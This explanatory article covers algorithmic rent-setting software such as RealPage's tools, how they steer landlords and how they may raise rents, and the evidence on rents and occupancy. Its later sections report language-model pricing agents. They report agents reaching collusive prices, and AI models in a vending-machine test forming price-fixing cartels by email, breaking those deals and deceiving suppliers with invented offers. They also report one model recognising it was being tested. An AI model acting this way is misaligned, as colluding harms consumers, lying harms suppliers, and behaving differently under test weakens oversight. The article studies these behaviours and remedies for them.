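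These reasons explain why a program would limit changes, but not why it would limit cuts more than increases. Suppose the right rent for a floor plan is always $1,700, but each day's calculation is equally likely to be $30 too high or $30 too low. Averaging every result would keep the rent close to $1,700. The governor in the earlier example would accept the high results but replace the low ones with an average of the daily results, so its recommendations would average about $1,715. If it averaged its own past recommendations instead, they would climb toward $1,730. Random errors would therefore raise the rent even if demand never changed.

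A landlord may still have a reason to cut rents more slowly than it raises them. If a tenant signs while the rent is $30 too low, the landlord loses $360 over a twelve-month lease. If the rent is $30 too high and drives away the week's only applicant, the landlord loses about $390, but that will rarely happen. In the normal season, raising the invented floor plan's rent from $1,700 to $1,750 drove away only one renter in seven. A programmer working only for the landlord could reasonably let rents be too high more often than too low, and tenants who signed while the rent was too high would overpay for the whole lease.

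## How the vendor steered landlords toward accepting its prices

The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage let landlords accept a recommended rent with almost no effort but made rejecting one slow and awkward. RealPage says its customers have "100% discretion" to accept or reject its recommendations and that it never punishes them for rejecting one.

### The morning review

RealPage asked property managers to review each night's rent recommendations, for both new leases and renewals, by 9:30 the next morning. Managers could accept all the recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time. Each rejection required "specific business commentary", even if the manager only wanted to keep the previous day's rent. A manager who wanted to keep every rent unchanged in a building with ten floor plans therefore had to write ten explanations.

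RealPage told managers that they needed a reason to reject a recommended price, and that preferring another price was not enough. They had to point to something the model couldn't account for, such as nearby construction or renovations in the building. This is a sensible way to gather information the program lacks. But a manager who thought the rent was too high because apartments were sitting empty would have had trouble meeting the standard, since the program's data already included the vacancies.

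The explanations usually went to a pricing advisor, a RealPage employee assigned to the landlord. The advisor put agreed prices into effect within an hour. If the advisor disagreed with a rejection, or a manager wanted to cut a rent that the program recommended raising, the dispute went to the landlord's regional manager, who was typically the property manager's boss. A RealPage manager told a client in training that the advisor would "stop the process" and contact the supervisors, as part of a system of "checks and balances."

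The boss might well have sided with the property manager, but many people would rather accept a rent that seems $30 too high than have that conversation every week.

Some landlords employed their own revenue managers, who could handle the rejections instead of RealPage's advisors. RealPage required these managers to take a multiday course, lead pricing calls and pass a written exam, and it sometimes trained staff from several landlords in the same session. In at least 683 zip codes, a single RealPage advisor was responsible for buildings managed by different landlords.

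### Auto-accept

By default, auto-accept allows rent changes of up to 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week without a manager's review. On a rent of $1,700, that would allow an increase of $51 in one day and $136 in a week. Four weeks at the weekly limit would raise the rent to about $2,313, although the program would rarely recommend such steep increases.

Landlords could change the limits, turn the feature off or choose partial acceptance. Suppose the daily limit is 4 percent and the program recommends raising a $1,700 rent by 5 percent, to $1,785. Partial acceptance raises the rent to $1,768 on the first day. If the recommendation is still $1,785 the next day, the remaining $17 is within the limit and also takes effect, so the limit delays the full increase by a day without prompting anyone to review it.

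RealPage instructed staff in internal guidance to confirm that auto-accept was on when a new client started. A training document described building enough trust that clients would eventually let it run with very wide limits and "accept all recommendations." If a landlord didn't want the feature, advisors were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0 percent, so that it would never accept a change. The advisor then only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits. If a client wasn't ready for auto-accept, RealPage suggested asking, "are they ready to use revenue management?"

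Competitors also compared their settings. In January 2018, Willow Bridge's director of revenue management asked Greystar's how it used auto-accept. The Greystar director supplied the company's standard daily and weekly limits, and later testified that the person asking was a "colleague." According to the Federal Register (2025), the proposed settlement with RealPage requires the company to ensure that certain features of its software don't help competing landlords align their prices.

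### Judging the software by revenue growth

Landlords who used the advisory service agreed to make revenue growth, instead of occupancy, their official measure of how well AIRM or YieldStar was working. They also agreed to quote renters only the software's prices and to change leasing agents' commissions to encourage revenue growth.

In the hypothetical building of 100 apartments, raising the rent from $800 to $900 empties ten apartments but increases revenue by 1.25 percent. A landlord who judges the software by revenue growth sees a small success, while one who looks at occupancy sees a fall from 100 percent to 90 and asks what went wrong.

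The change in commissions could also discourage leasing agents from warning that a rent is too high. They are well placed to notice because they meet applicants and see them walk away. In the winter example, signing four leases at $1,500 instead of six at $1,400 eventually brings the landlord an extra $1,000 a month. An agent who earns $100 per lease loses $200 and has a reason to complain, while an agent whose bonus depends on the building's revenue gains.

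Camden's early results with YieldStar look different depending on whether they are judged by revenue or by tenant turnover. In 2006, after Camden adopted the software, its turnover rate rose by about 15 percentage points and its revenue grew by 7.4 percent, though the market may explain much of that growth. Camden's chief executive, Ric Campo, counted the departures as part of the success, later telling a trade publication that "driving revenue and pushing people out" had brought in $10 million. When ProPublica reminded him of the remark, he said it "sounds awful" and didn't reflect how Camden sees its renters today.

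Because the software already maximizes revenue, measuring revenue growth can reveal poor forecasts but not whether the prices that raise revenue also leave more homes empty. Revenue is still a reasonable thing for a landlord to measure, since a manager can fill any building by charging too little, and an empty apartment does reduce revenue if nothing else changes. Landlords could also still see their vacancies, as the complaints of 2022 and 2023 show.

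Changing what managers see can also make them follow a program's recommendations more closely. Felipe Caro and Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven clearance sales at the clothing chain Zara, where managers could adopt or override recommended markdowns. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, managers followed the recommendations more often after Zara changed the information on their screens to emphasize revenue, even though the underlying optimization stayed the same.

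### How often landlords accepted

Published acceptance rates for RealPage's recommended rents vary widely. In June 2024, the trade publication Multifamily Dive reported two that seem to conflict. The attorney general of the District of Columbia had alleged that landlords followed the recommendations more than 90 percent of the time, while RealPage said landlords accepted fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases.

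| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Final rent within 1 percent of the recommendation, new leases, January 2017 to June 2023 | 40–50% |
| Department of Justice | Final rent within 2.5 percent | Nearly 60% |
| Department of Justice | Final rent within 5 percent | Over 85% |
| RealPage, October 2022 | Pricing decisions on which it expects a landlord to follow the software | About 80–95% |
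| ProPublica, citing former RealPage employees | Recommendations that landlords adopt | Up to 90% |

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted only if the final rent is within 1 percent of it. Suppose yesterday's rent was $1,700 and the program recommends $1,750. If the manager settles on $1,725, the rent is 1.4 percent below the recommendation and counts as a rejection, even though the manager adopted half the recommended increase. The government prefers wider definitions for this reason.

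The wider definitions have the opposite flaw, because they can count an ignored recommendation as accepted. A manager who ignores the recommendation and keeps the rent at $1,700 is still within 5 percent of it. Even RealPage's definition has this problem when the recommended change is small. A manager who keeps the rent at $1,700 when the program recommends $1,710 has "accepted" the recommendation. The 85 percent figure therefore shows that final rents were usually close to the recommended ones, but they may have been close largely because rents changed little from day to day.

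The former employees may have been using yet another measure. Ryan Kimura, a former RealPage executive, told ProPublica that property staff typically pushed back on 10 to 20 percent of recommendations. Some of the staff who didn't push back may still have charged a slightly different rent. RealPage's interests also changed over these years. A high acceptance rate suggests that customers trust the product, but a low rate helps the defense once RealPage and its customers face price-fixing suits.

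One RealPage employee thought the gap between recommended and final rents measured influence better than a count of acceptances did. But that gap doesn't show what the landlord would have charged without the software. When a landlord rejected the recommended rent for a floor plan, the later adjustments for lease expirations still applied, and none of these acceptance rates include them.

RealPage's executives have at times claimed that its software has a great deal of influence over rents. At a company event in 2021, after rents had risen by as much as 14.5 percent, Andrew Bowen said of the software, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." He added that few property managers would raise rents by double digits in a month if they set them by hand. His remarks were sales talk, and rents were also rising in buildings that didn't use the software.

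### When managers are slow to act

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) has better data on how managers use recommendations. The data cover nine hotels, mostly resorts with about 50 rooms each, over about 14 months, and include almost 6 million daily observations of recommended and actual prices. An outside company recommended a price for each room and arrival date, and the hotel's manager decided what to charge.

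Recommendations for a given room and date changed about once a week, but managers changed the price only about once every five weeks. When they did, they copied the recommendation exactly 84 percent of the time. If it had moved by more than 10 percent, they copied it 95 percent of the time. (These rates cover rooms whose price had previously matched the recommendation. For all rooms, they were about 67 and 86 percent.)

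Managers checked large changes less carefully than small ones, which Garcia and colleagues explain by the effort involved. Accepting a recommendation took one click, while setting a price by hand meant opening other screens and typing it in. A large recommended change gets even a busy manager's attention, but a busy manager is also the most likely to click "accept" and move on. This is a problem for a feature like auto-accept, which is supposed to handle small changes automatically and leave large ones to human judgment.

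The company that made the recommendations advertised its clients' revenue gains, and changing a price took it no effort. It therefore had a reason to want more frequent changes than the managers did, and exaggerating its recommendations was one way to get them. Suppose the algorithm's information supports raising a €100 room to €110. Recommending €112 makes the current price look further off, so the manager is more likely to act. But a manager who copies the recommendation charges €2 too much.

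Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommendations exaggerated both price increases and price cuts by a factor of about 1.2. They couldn't see the algorithm, so this estimate depends on their model of how managers and the vendor respond to each other. One piece of evidence is that when managers set prices by hand, they changed them by about 0.72 percent on average for every 1 percent change in the recommendation, as if they expected some exaggeration. Recommendations could therefore influence prices even when managers didn't copy them.

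The managers' decisions reduced the hotels' losses from mispricing by only 1 to 3 percent compared with never changing prices. Letting the algorithm set every price would have reduced them by 4 to 36 percent, mostly because prices would have changed more often. The managers potentially had better information than the algorithm, but using it took so much effort that they rarely did. These figures measure the hotels' profits and leave out the effect on guests.

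Doing nothing was easiest for the hotel managers, but RealPage required landlords to give a written reason for keeping yesterday's rent, which made accepting the new one easiest. RealPage therefore had less need to exaggerate its recommendations to get landlords to act.

### Whether human review corrects prices

RealPage discourages overrides, arguing that people price badly when they rely on their feelings. Jeffrey Roper, who helped develop YieldStar, told ProPublica that leasing agents hesitated to raise rents because they were often peers of the renters. "There's way too much empathy going on here," he said. A client told RealPage that its checks were useful because they stopped property managers from acting on emotion.

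Some evidence from other industries supports this. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* describes an experiment at an aluminum retailer in which each salesperson saw the price predicted by a model of their own past pricing. This raised profits on the affected quotes by 11 percent, apparently by making the salespeople more consistent. They still did better than the models on unusual or complex orders.

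People can also err by charging too much. In a field experiment at a pharmacy chain, store managers who gained control over prices tended to raise them, according to *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*.

RealPage also argues that fixed prices help landlords comply with fair housing laws, because staff who bargain may give some applicants a better deal than others. This is a good reason to limit private discounts, but a weaker reason to discourage a manager from lowering a floor plan's rent for everyone.

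RealPage advises landlords that agreeing with the model 100 percent of the time may be a sign of ineffective use, and Kimura compared a landlord who does so to someone wearing a blindfold and pushing a button. This advice is hard to reconcile with the training document's goal of clients who "accept all recommendations." RealPage cites Hurricane Harvey, which displaced many Houston households in 2017, as an example of what a model can miss. Demand for apartments jumped, but many landlords capped their rents. They probably gave up revenue by doing so, so their decision corrected for something the program's objective omits.

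Staff could also get the software's recommended rents changed in ordinary times. Nicole Lott managed a building near Dallas where YieldStar recommended steep increases and leasing "slowed down to a crawl." She and other staff asked the part of their company that oversaw the software for a review, and the landlord then raised rents more gradually. Lott told ProPublica that the staff were right about some of the rents and may have been wrong about others.

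*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports that human control lowered prices substantially. In the laboratory experiment, 300 participants played as competing sellers in pairs. Buyers would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper seller. One group set their own prices, a second could hand pricing over to an algorithm for a whole game, and a third could take the algorithm's advice but override it. The algorithm charged 4 as long as the other seller did, and dropped to 1 if the other seller undercut it.

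By the last of five games, the average market price was about 3.1 without the algorithm, 2.7 when participants could hand over control and 2.2 when they could override its advice. Participants often undercut the recommended price of 4. They also ignored advice to charge 1 for a round, though the algorithm would recommend 4 again only after both sellers had done so. Buyers gained largely because the sellers failed to cooperate, not because anyone had judged the price of 4 unfair. Nobody had to justify an override in writing or to a boss, so the experiment shows what people may do when overriding is easy.

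*Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* describes two experiments, covering more than 700,000 products, in which the online retailer Zalando tried being more selective about which price overrides to allow. The first blocked human price changes on products where a profit-margin forecast predicted the changes would do poorly. This takes less of a manager's time than demanding a reason for every override, and it leaves the more promising overrides alone. But a landlord who used the same test would still block a rent cut that filled an apartment and slightly reduced profit, even if the new tenant gained far more than the landlord lost.

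## How separate pricing programs can raise prices together

A tenant who leaves because the rent went up often moves into a competing building. Someone who owned both buildings would keep that tenant, so they would worry less about raising the rent. Separate pricing programs can end up recommending the rent such an owner would choose, even if each program maximizes revenue for only one building.

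### One building and the whole market

Residual demand is the demand one seller faces while its rivals hold their prices fixed, and market demand is the demand sellers face when they all change their prices together. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated both for American apartments. The White House Council of Economic Advisers used their figures in a December 2024 analysis of rent software, reporting a median elasticity of −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for the whole market (CEA, 2024).

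Suppose a building has 100 tenants who each pay $1,500 a month, and each occupied apartment costs the landlord $1,000 a month. If this landlord alone raises the rent by 1 percent, or $15, nearly five tenants leave and monthly profit falls by about $970. If every landlord in the market raises rents by 1 percent, each building loses only about two tenants and each landlord's monthly profit rises by about $500. The other three tenants who would have left stay because competing buildings have raised their rents too.

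At the most profitable rent p, the size of the elasticity, e, equals p/(p − c), where c is the cost of one more occupied apartment. Rearranging gives the markup formula:

(p − c)/p = 1/e, or p = c × e/(e − 1)

For an apartment that costs $1,000, an elasticity of 4.79 gives a rent of $1,264. An elasticity of 1.93 gives $2,075.

These figures are outer bounds rather than predictions. Rents would reach $2,075 only if one party set the rent of every apartment in the market. The formula also treats the elasticity as constant, but renters usually become more sensitive to price as rents climb, so an estimate made at today's rents is a poor guide to what would happen $800 higher. The lower figure, $1,264, assumes the landlord can always house one more tenant. When buildings are full, even landlords in strong competition will charge more than that.

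The CEA assumed that a group of buildings sharing the same software faces an elasticity somewhere between the two estimates, depending on the group's share of all apartments. In the example, this gives:

| Share of apartments in the group | Elasticity | Rent if the group prices as one firm | Increase over independent pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 4.79 | $1,264 | $0 |
| 20% | 4.22 | $1,311 | $47 |
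| 40% | 3.65 | $1,378 | $114 |
| 60% | 3.07 | $1,482 | $218 |
| 100% | 1.93 | $2,075 | $811 |

Most of the increase comes at shares that no vendor has reached in a whole city. But the White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) acknowledges that the CEA's data cover metropolitan areas, not individual apartments. Two buildings on the same street compete much more closely than two at opposite ends of Dallas, so one program can price most of a renter's options in a neighborhood even when its citywide share is low.

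RealPage's spokeswoman, Jennifer Bowcock, objected to "the erroneous assumption that all property managers are setting coordinated rents," Axios (2024) reported. The CEA did assume coordination when it calculated what coordination would cost, and it also assumed that landlords would compete without the software. Whether software produces coordination depends on how the programs work, and it could do so in at least four ways.

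### A shared estimate of demand

RealPage publicly describes its software as using pooled rent data from many sources to help determine the elasticity of demand (quoted in a slide presentation by Calder-Wang, 2026). Pooled data can produce either of the two elasticities. Comparing a building that raised its rent with neighbors that didn't gives the elasticity of residual demand. If an analyst sees only that rents rose by 3 percent across a neighborhood and few people left, the estimate will be close to the elasticity of market demand.

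An analyst can easily end up between the two by accident. Suppose that whenever a building raises its rent, its competitors raise theirs by half as much, perhaps because they use the same software. If the analyst leaves competitors' rents out of the calculation, the estimated elasticity will be about 3.36, and the most profitable rent in the example will appear to be $1,424 instead of $1,264.

If all the landlords follow the recommendation, few tenants leave, as the program predicted, so the landlords' own results would seem to confirm the error. A landlord would discover the mistake only by charging less than everyone else and seeing the building fill.

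Nobody has to intend any of this. A vendor could also choose the market elasticity on purpose, and the rents would look the same.

### Programs that ignore competitors

Landlords can make the same error without sharing a vendor or any data. Suppose two landlords buy programs from different companies. Each program uses only its own building's rents and leases and has no record of what the building across the street charges.

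If two competing landlords' programs tend to raise rents in the same weeks, each landlord will lose few tenants after an increase because the building across the street is getting more expensive too. Each program will then underestimate how sensitive its renters are to rent increases and settle on a rent that is too high for a competitive market. This can happen even if each program's developers don't know that the other program exists.

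If the two programs change rents at unrelated times, the competitor's changes average out and the estimate comes close to the true residual elasticity. A vendor can therefore reduce the problem by occasionally varying each building's rent at random, although this means knowingly charging some tenants the wrong rent.

Customers can also benefit when a company ignores its competitors' prices, as the large airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied did. Betancourt and colleagues modeled competing airlines and found that the pricing shortcuts airlines commonly use produced higher welfare than the fully strategic prices their model predicted.

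### Programs that follow each other's rents

Suppose two buildings make up an entire local market, and one landlord's program always charges the same rent as the other landlord. The second landlord soon learns that changing the rent moves few tenants between the buildings, because the program matches each change by the next morning. The second landlord now faces market demand instead of residual demand, and in the earlier example would have a reason to charge $2,075 instead of $1,264. This can happen even if the two landlords have never spoken and the first only wanted to stay competitive.

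*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) similarly argues that automated pricing can raise prices in markets generally without collusion, and that a single firm with a better algorithm can start the increase.

Looser rules also feed back on one another. Suppose two programs each raise their own building's rent by 50 cents for every dollar the other building's rent goes up. The first building raises its rent by $30 because an employer is moving in nearby. The second follows with $15, the first adds $7.50, and so on until the first building's rent is up by $40 and the second's by $20. If the programs matched each other dollar for dollar, rents would keep rising until something other than the rule, such as a shortage of applicants, stopped them.

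YieldStar and AIRM could follow a change in the peers' market range dollar for dollar, but other features slowed the cycle. The range was based on many buildings, so one landlord's increase might barely move it. It was also based on signed leases, so a rent that no tenant accepted had no effect on other landlords' rents. The cycle can also lower rents, unless a rule such as the hard floor blocks the cuts.

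A landlord can have good reasons to follow its neighbors' rents, since they help it avoid charging too little or too much. But software follows them faster and more consistently than leasing staff who check rents by phone, so a competitor that lowers its rent has less time to win tenants before others lower theirs.

### Learning high prices by trial and error

Some pricing programs start with no estimate of demand. In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple programs of this kind could reach high prices on their own. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it might charge in each situation. It tries different prices and adjusts the scores based on the resulting profit.

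*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes a system of rewards and punishments that those programs learned without being told to cooperate. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds, then gradually returned to the higher price. A price cut therefore brought a brief gain followed by a longer loss.

There are good reasons to doubt that this happens often in real markets. The programs need a long and costly training period, and a competitor who understands them can easily exploit them. Calvano's sellers could also serve any number of customers forever, which airlines and landlords can't. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) notes that punishment works only if enough time remains for it to hurt. If an airline cuts its fare on the last day before a flight leaves,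 its rivals can't punish it by cutting their fares the next day.

Landlords have no such deadline, but a landlord with a full building can't punish a competitor by taking its tenants. The government's description of AIRM also doesn't fit this kind of learning. AIRM predicted leases from past records, and the government describes no step in its nightly calculation that tried out rents to see how rivals would react.

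Hiding rivals' prices from a learning program may not make high prices less likely. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) tested this in simulated markets with three and five sellers, and the results were comparable to those from programs that could observe rivals' prices.

### Language models as price setters

A firm can use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to set prices without training it specially for the task. Fish and colleagues gave two simulated firms one model each and ran the market for 300 rounds. In each round, each model received the prices and its own firm's sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, plus the notes it had written in the previous round. The models could communicate only through their prices.

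The goal in all the instructions was the highest possible long-run profit. One version added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability." The other added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold" and encouraged some risky experiments. The researchers ran each version 21 times with OpenAI's GPT-4.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive benchmark, the price at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its own price alone. Prices were substantially higher with the first version, and total profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. Even with the first version, the model consistently answered yes when asked whether undercutting a competitor increases sales, so the extra sentence about lower prices and sales didn't add new information.

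To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers searched the models' notes for mentions of a price war. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned one, 221 were closer to expressing a wish to avoid it than a wish to start it. The researchers then rewound the simulations to earlier rounds, replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the next round. Prices rose substantially. This is good evidence that such notes can raise prices, but the 239 sentences came from more than 88,000, so avoiding price wars may explain only part of the pattern.

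The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, but they depend on which model a firm uses. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs of each version. With the wording about profitability, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive benchmark, but only about 5 percent above the monopoly price. With the wording about undercutting, the average price was below the competitive benchmark.

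Garra also tested three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but only partly solved the problem. Simulated damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a seller that charged random prices had the largest effect.

A manager who writes "do not undermine profitability" is not asking for a cartel, and would have no obvious reason to think the sentence affects competitors' prices. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted generative AI pricing tools, though that alone doesn't show that a language model chooses the fares.

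### Cartels in a vending machine test

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI testing company Andon Labs, a language model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Its instructions say it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance." In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location, and each gets its own score. The models can email one another, so they can make explicit price agreements, which the models in Fish's experiment could not.

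In a summer 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 emailed one another under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices once they learned their machines would compete (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). All three were paying $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, making its machine the cheapest on the street (Reece, 2026).

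Price agreements have always had this weakness, which limits the harm they do, but some models kept making them. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three newer models colluded in the four Arena games they played against one another in September. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, so a model could do well without colluding. However, all three models still deceived their suppliers, for example by quoting offers from competitors that didn't exist.

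These results come from small numbers of games, and models may act differently when they recognize a test. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, recognized that it was in a simulation and recalled details from the paper describing it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Although that was in the single-player version, a firm that lets a model set its prices can't be sure that good behavior in such a test will carry over to real customers.

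### Could shared data make landlords compete harder?

Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and D. Daniel Sokol argue that in markets like rental housing, sharing data can lower prices. Their April 2026 paper, *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, compares landlords who set rents knowing only how full their own buildings are, landlords who know how full every building is, and landlords who set rents together to maximize their combined profit.

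Renters in the model arrive and leave at random, and may choose not to rent any of the apartments. They can't choose a full building until someone leaves.

A landlord with several vacancies may not know whether the building across the street is full. If the landlord knows it is full, they can charge more because renters have nowhere else to go. If they know it has vacancies, they lower the rent to compete for renters. If they don't know, they set a rent somewhere in between. In Froeb and colleagues' simulations, competition became more intense overall when landlords shared this information.

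Their second result is that landlords would gain little by coordinating when competing buildings are full. In the earlier example, a 1 percent increase in one building's rent drove away nearly five tenants, and about three of them went to competitors. If the competitors are full, those three can't move there, so many of them stay and pay the higher rent. The landlord therefore already faces something close to market demand without an agreement. Froeb and colleagues first ask whether the gain from coordinating would be large enough to justify the antitrust risk. Much of the debate is instead about whether competitors could keep prices high by threatening to punish anyone who cuts them.

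The mechanism is sound, but rents can be high even when landlords gain little from coordinating. When few apartments are vacant, each landlord already has much of the pricing power that an agreement would otherwise provide.

The results also depend on the simplifying assumptions that demand follows a standard logit formula and that landlords know how demand works. They come from computed examples rather than a proof that covers every market. The landlords in the model share occupancy data, while RealPage's programs also used rents from signed leases. In the first two versions of the model, landlords price independently by assumption, so they can't show what happens if a vendor uses the wrong elasticity or ties one building's rent to another's. Froeb and Tschantz have consulted on price-fixing cases, which is a reason to look closely at these choices but not to dismiss the argument.

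Results from other models of markets with reusable stock are less encouraging. *Asymmetric Information in Dynamic Lending Games* (Atanasov, Mallmann-Trenn and Ventre, 2026) models lenders who rent out identical items to borrowers who take the cheapest offer. Borrowers accept any fee the model allows, so information about rivals' stock changes what borrowers pay but not how many items they can borrow. The effect on fees depended on who received the information and how demand compared with supply.

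In one case, a lender with three items competed with a lender with one. Moving the information from the larger lender to the smaller one increased both lenders' profits. Atanasov and colleagues also cite work by Garcia and others in which sellers who told each other how much capacity they had left earned higher profits than sellers who kept it private.

Froeb and colleagues' reasoning suggests that landlords gain most from coordination when competing buildings have vacancies, because a landlord acting alone would then lose the most tenants to them. The hard floor and revenue protection allegedly blocked rent cuts in such weak markets.

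## What the data show about rents, occupancy and welfare

In theory, landlords who share pricing software could charge either more or less than they would on their own. Calder-Wang and Kim tried to measure which happened. The February 18, 2026, version of their paper covers 37,216 apartment buildings in 50 large American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019.

### Who used the software

The rent and occupancy figures come from surveys of owners and managers by Moody's, a financial data company. By 2019 the buildings contained 7.2 million apartments, about half of the country's market-rate rental apartments.

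The two researchers had to infer which management companies used the software, and they assumed that companies kept using a program after adopting it. That seems reasonable, since RealPage reported that more than 96 percent of its users renewed in 2019. By that year, 9,138 of the buildings had the software.

A bigger problem is that Moody's recorded only who managed each building in 2019. Greystar, the largest manager, adopted software in 2010. If it took over a building in 2015, the data wrongly show that building as using the software from 2010 to 2015. Mistakes like this make users and non-users look more alike than they were, so the true differences are probably somewhat larger than the estimates.

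Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading because buildings with the software were newer, dating from 1995 on average, compared with 1980 for those without it. Users charged about 27 percent more rent than non-users and had an occupancy of 91.6 percent, compared with 93.6 percent. RealPage has said that its customers have lower vacancy rates than the national average, which these figures don't support. But they don't show that the software lowers occupancy either, because a new luxury tower can take a year or more to fill.

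### Recession and recovery

For a fairer comparison, Calder-Wang and Kim measured how rents changed after a building's manager adopted the software, relative to buildings without it in the same metropolitan area and the same quarter of the rent range. If rents fell by 6 percent at a building using the software and by 2 percent at similar buildings without it, they would attribute the extra 4 percentage points to the software. They used only buildings completed before 2005, so new construction doesn't affect this result.

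| Year | Users' rent compared with similar buildings | Users' occupancy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −0.9%* | +0.3* |
| 2009 | −3.7% | +0.4* |
| 2010 | −0.7%* | −0.2* |
| 2014 | +1.8% | −0.6 |
| 2015 | +2.7% | −0.7 |
| 2016 | +2.5% | −0.6 |

(An asterisk marks a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero.)

On the average asking rent of $1,374, buildings using the software charged about $51 a month less than similar buildings without it in 2009 and about $37 more in 2015.

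A landlord who reacts slowly to a recession keeps last year's rent, which is now too high, and loses tenants. Software that detects the fall in demand sooner would recommend a lower rent and keep the building fuller. Calder-Wang and Kim call this responsive pricing. Landlords who coordinated would instead charge at least as much as their competitors and accept more vacancies, in good times and bad. Coordination therefore can't explain why rents fell further in 2009 for landlords using the software than for other landlords, although a smaller degree of coordination could have occurred at the same time. In a recovery, both explanations predict that users will have higher rents and more vacancies, so data from the later years can't distinguish between them.

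Other comparisons point to responsive pricing. Buildings that adopted the software in 2008 or 2009 charged less over the next few years than similar buildings, while those that adopted it in 2010 or 2011 charged more. Users' rents relative to similar buildings were also lower in cities where unemployment rose more.

Managers might have adopted the software because local conditions were changing, in which case the software wouldn't be the cause of the rent changes. To address this, the researchers predicted each building's adoption from how common the software was in the other cities where its manager worked. A manager with many buildings in Seattle, where the software is widespread, is more likely to use it in Dallas, regardless of conditions in Dallas. Rents followed the same pattern with this method, but the estimated cut in 2009 was 16 percent, which is hard to believe.

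The evidence on occupancy in the recession is weaker than that on rents. Calder-Wang and Kim conclude that users of the software kept their buildings fuller, but the gain of 0.4 points in 2009 could be due to chance. An older statistical method shows a clearer gain of 0.3 points, and the method based on other cities suggests a small loss.

The rent figures are also limited because they cover only asking rents. In a bad year, a landlord may leave the asking rent unchanged and offer a free month, which cuts the rent on a twelve-month lease by about 8 percent. If software users cut their asking rents while other landlords offered free months, the true difference in rents in 2009 was smaller than 3.7 percent.

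In 2015, the higher rent and lower occupancy together would have given users about 2 percent more revenue per apartment. That is well below what LRO's developer once predicted, but close to the early gains in operating income that Camden and Equity Residential reported. Users managed about 570,000 of the apartments in 2009 and 1.9 million in 2015, so far more tenants paid the higher rents than the lower ones.

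### Where neighbors share the software

Coordination is more profitable when more of a building's competitors take part, so its effects should grow as more buildings in a neighborhood use the same software. An earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper compared whole markets and found higher rents and lower occupancy where the software was more common. The 2026 version compares census tracts (areas of a few thousand people) within the same metropolitan area, because cities differ in too many other ways.

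When the share of a tract's apartments using YieldStar rises by 10 percentage points, YieldStar buildings there charge about 0.4 percent more and their occupancy falls by 0.4 points. When LRO's share rises by the same amount, LRO buildings charge about 0.7 percent more and their occupancy falls by 0.6 points. For both groups of buildings, the share of apartments using the other program makes no clear difference.

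Responsive pricing wouldn't produce higher rents with lower occupancy. In a boom, landlords who are slow to adjust rents charge too little and fill up with people who might otherwise have rented from a software user. As more landlords adopt the software, fewer make this mistake, so each user gets higher rents and more tenants. In a recession, slow landlords charge too much and lose tenants to users. As more landlords adopt the software, users gain fewer tenants this way, so their rents and occupancy both fall.

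Coordination could explain higher rents and lower occupancy, but so could rising costs. If insurance or property taxes rose fastest in the tracts where the software spread, landlords there would charge more and house fewer people even without coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim think this unlikely but can't rule it out.

They also argue that rising demand can't be the cause, since it would fill apartments. But new construction could be. A new tower is more likely than an old building to have the software, and it draws tenants away from nearby buildings. If new shops and restaurants arrive with the tower, nearby rents could also rise.

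The pattern is less robust for YieldStar than for LRO. When the researchers use ZIP codes instead of tracts, YieldStar's effects on rent and occupancy become too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Landlords also seem to gain little. A 10-percentage-point rise in LRO's share would increase revenue per apartment by only about 0.1 percent, because vacancies would offset most of the extra rent. For YieldStar, they would offset all of it. Landlords would save the cost of serving tenants in the vacant apartments, but that would be a small gain if they were coordinating successfully.

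### The conduct test

To separate coordination from costs, Calder-Wang and Kim ran a conduct test on ten cities, including Atlanta, Dallas, Los Angeles and Seattle. The test compares a model in which each owner sets rents to maximize its own profit with one in which all owners using the same program maximize their combined profit.

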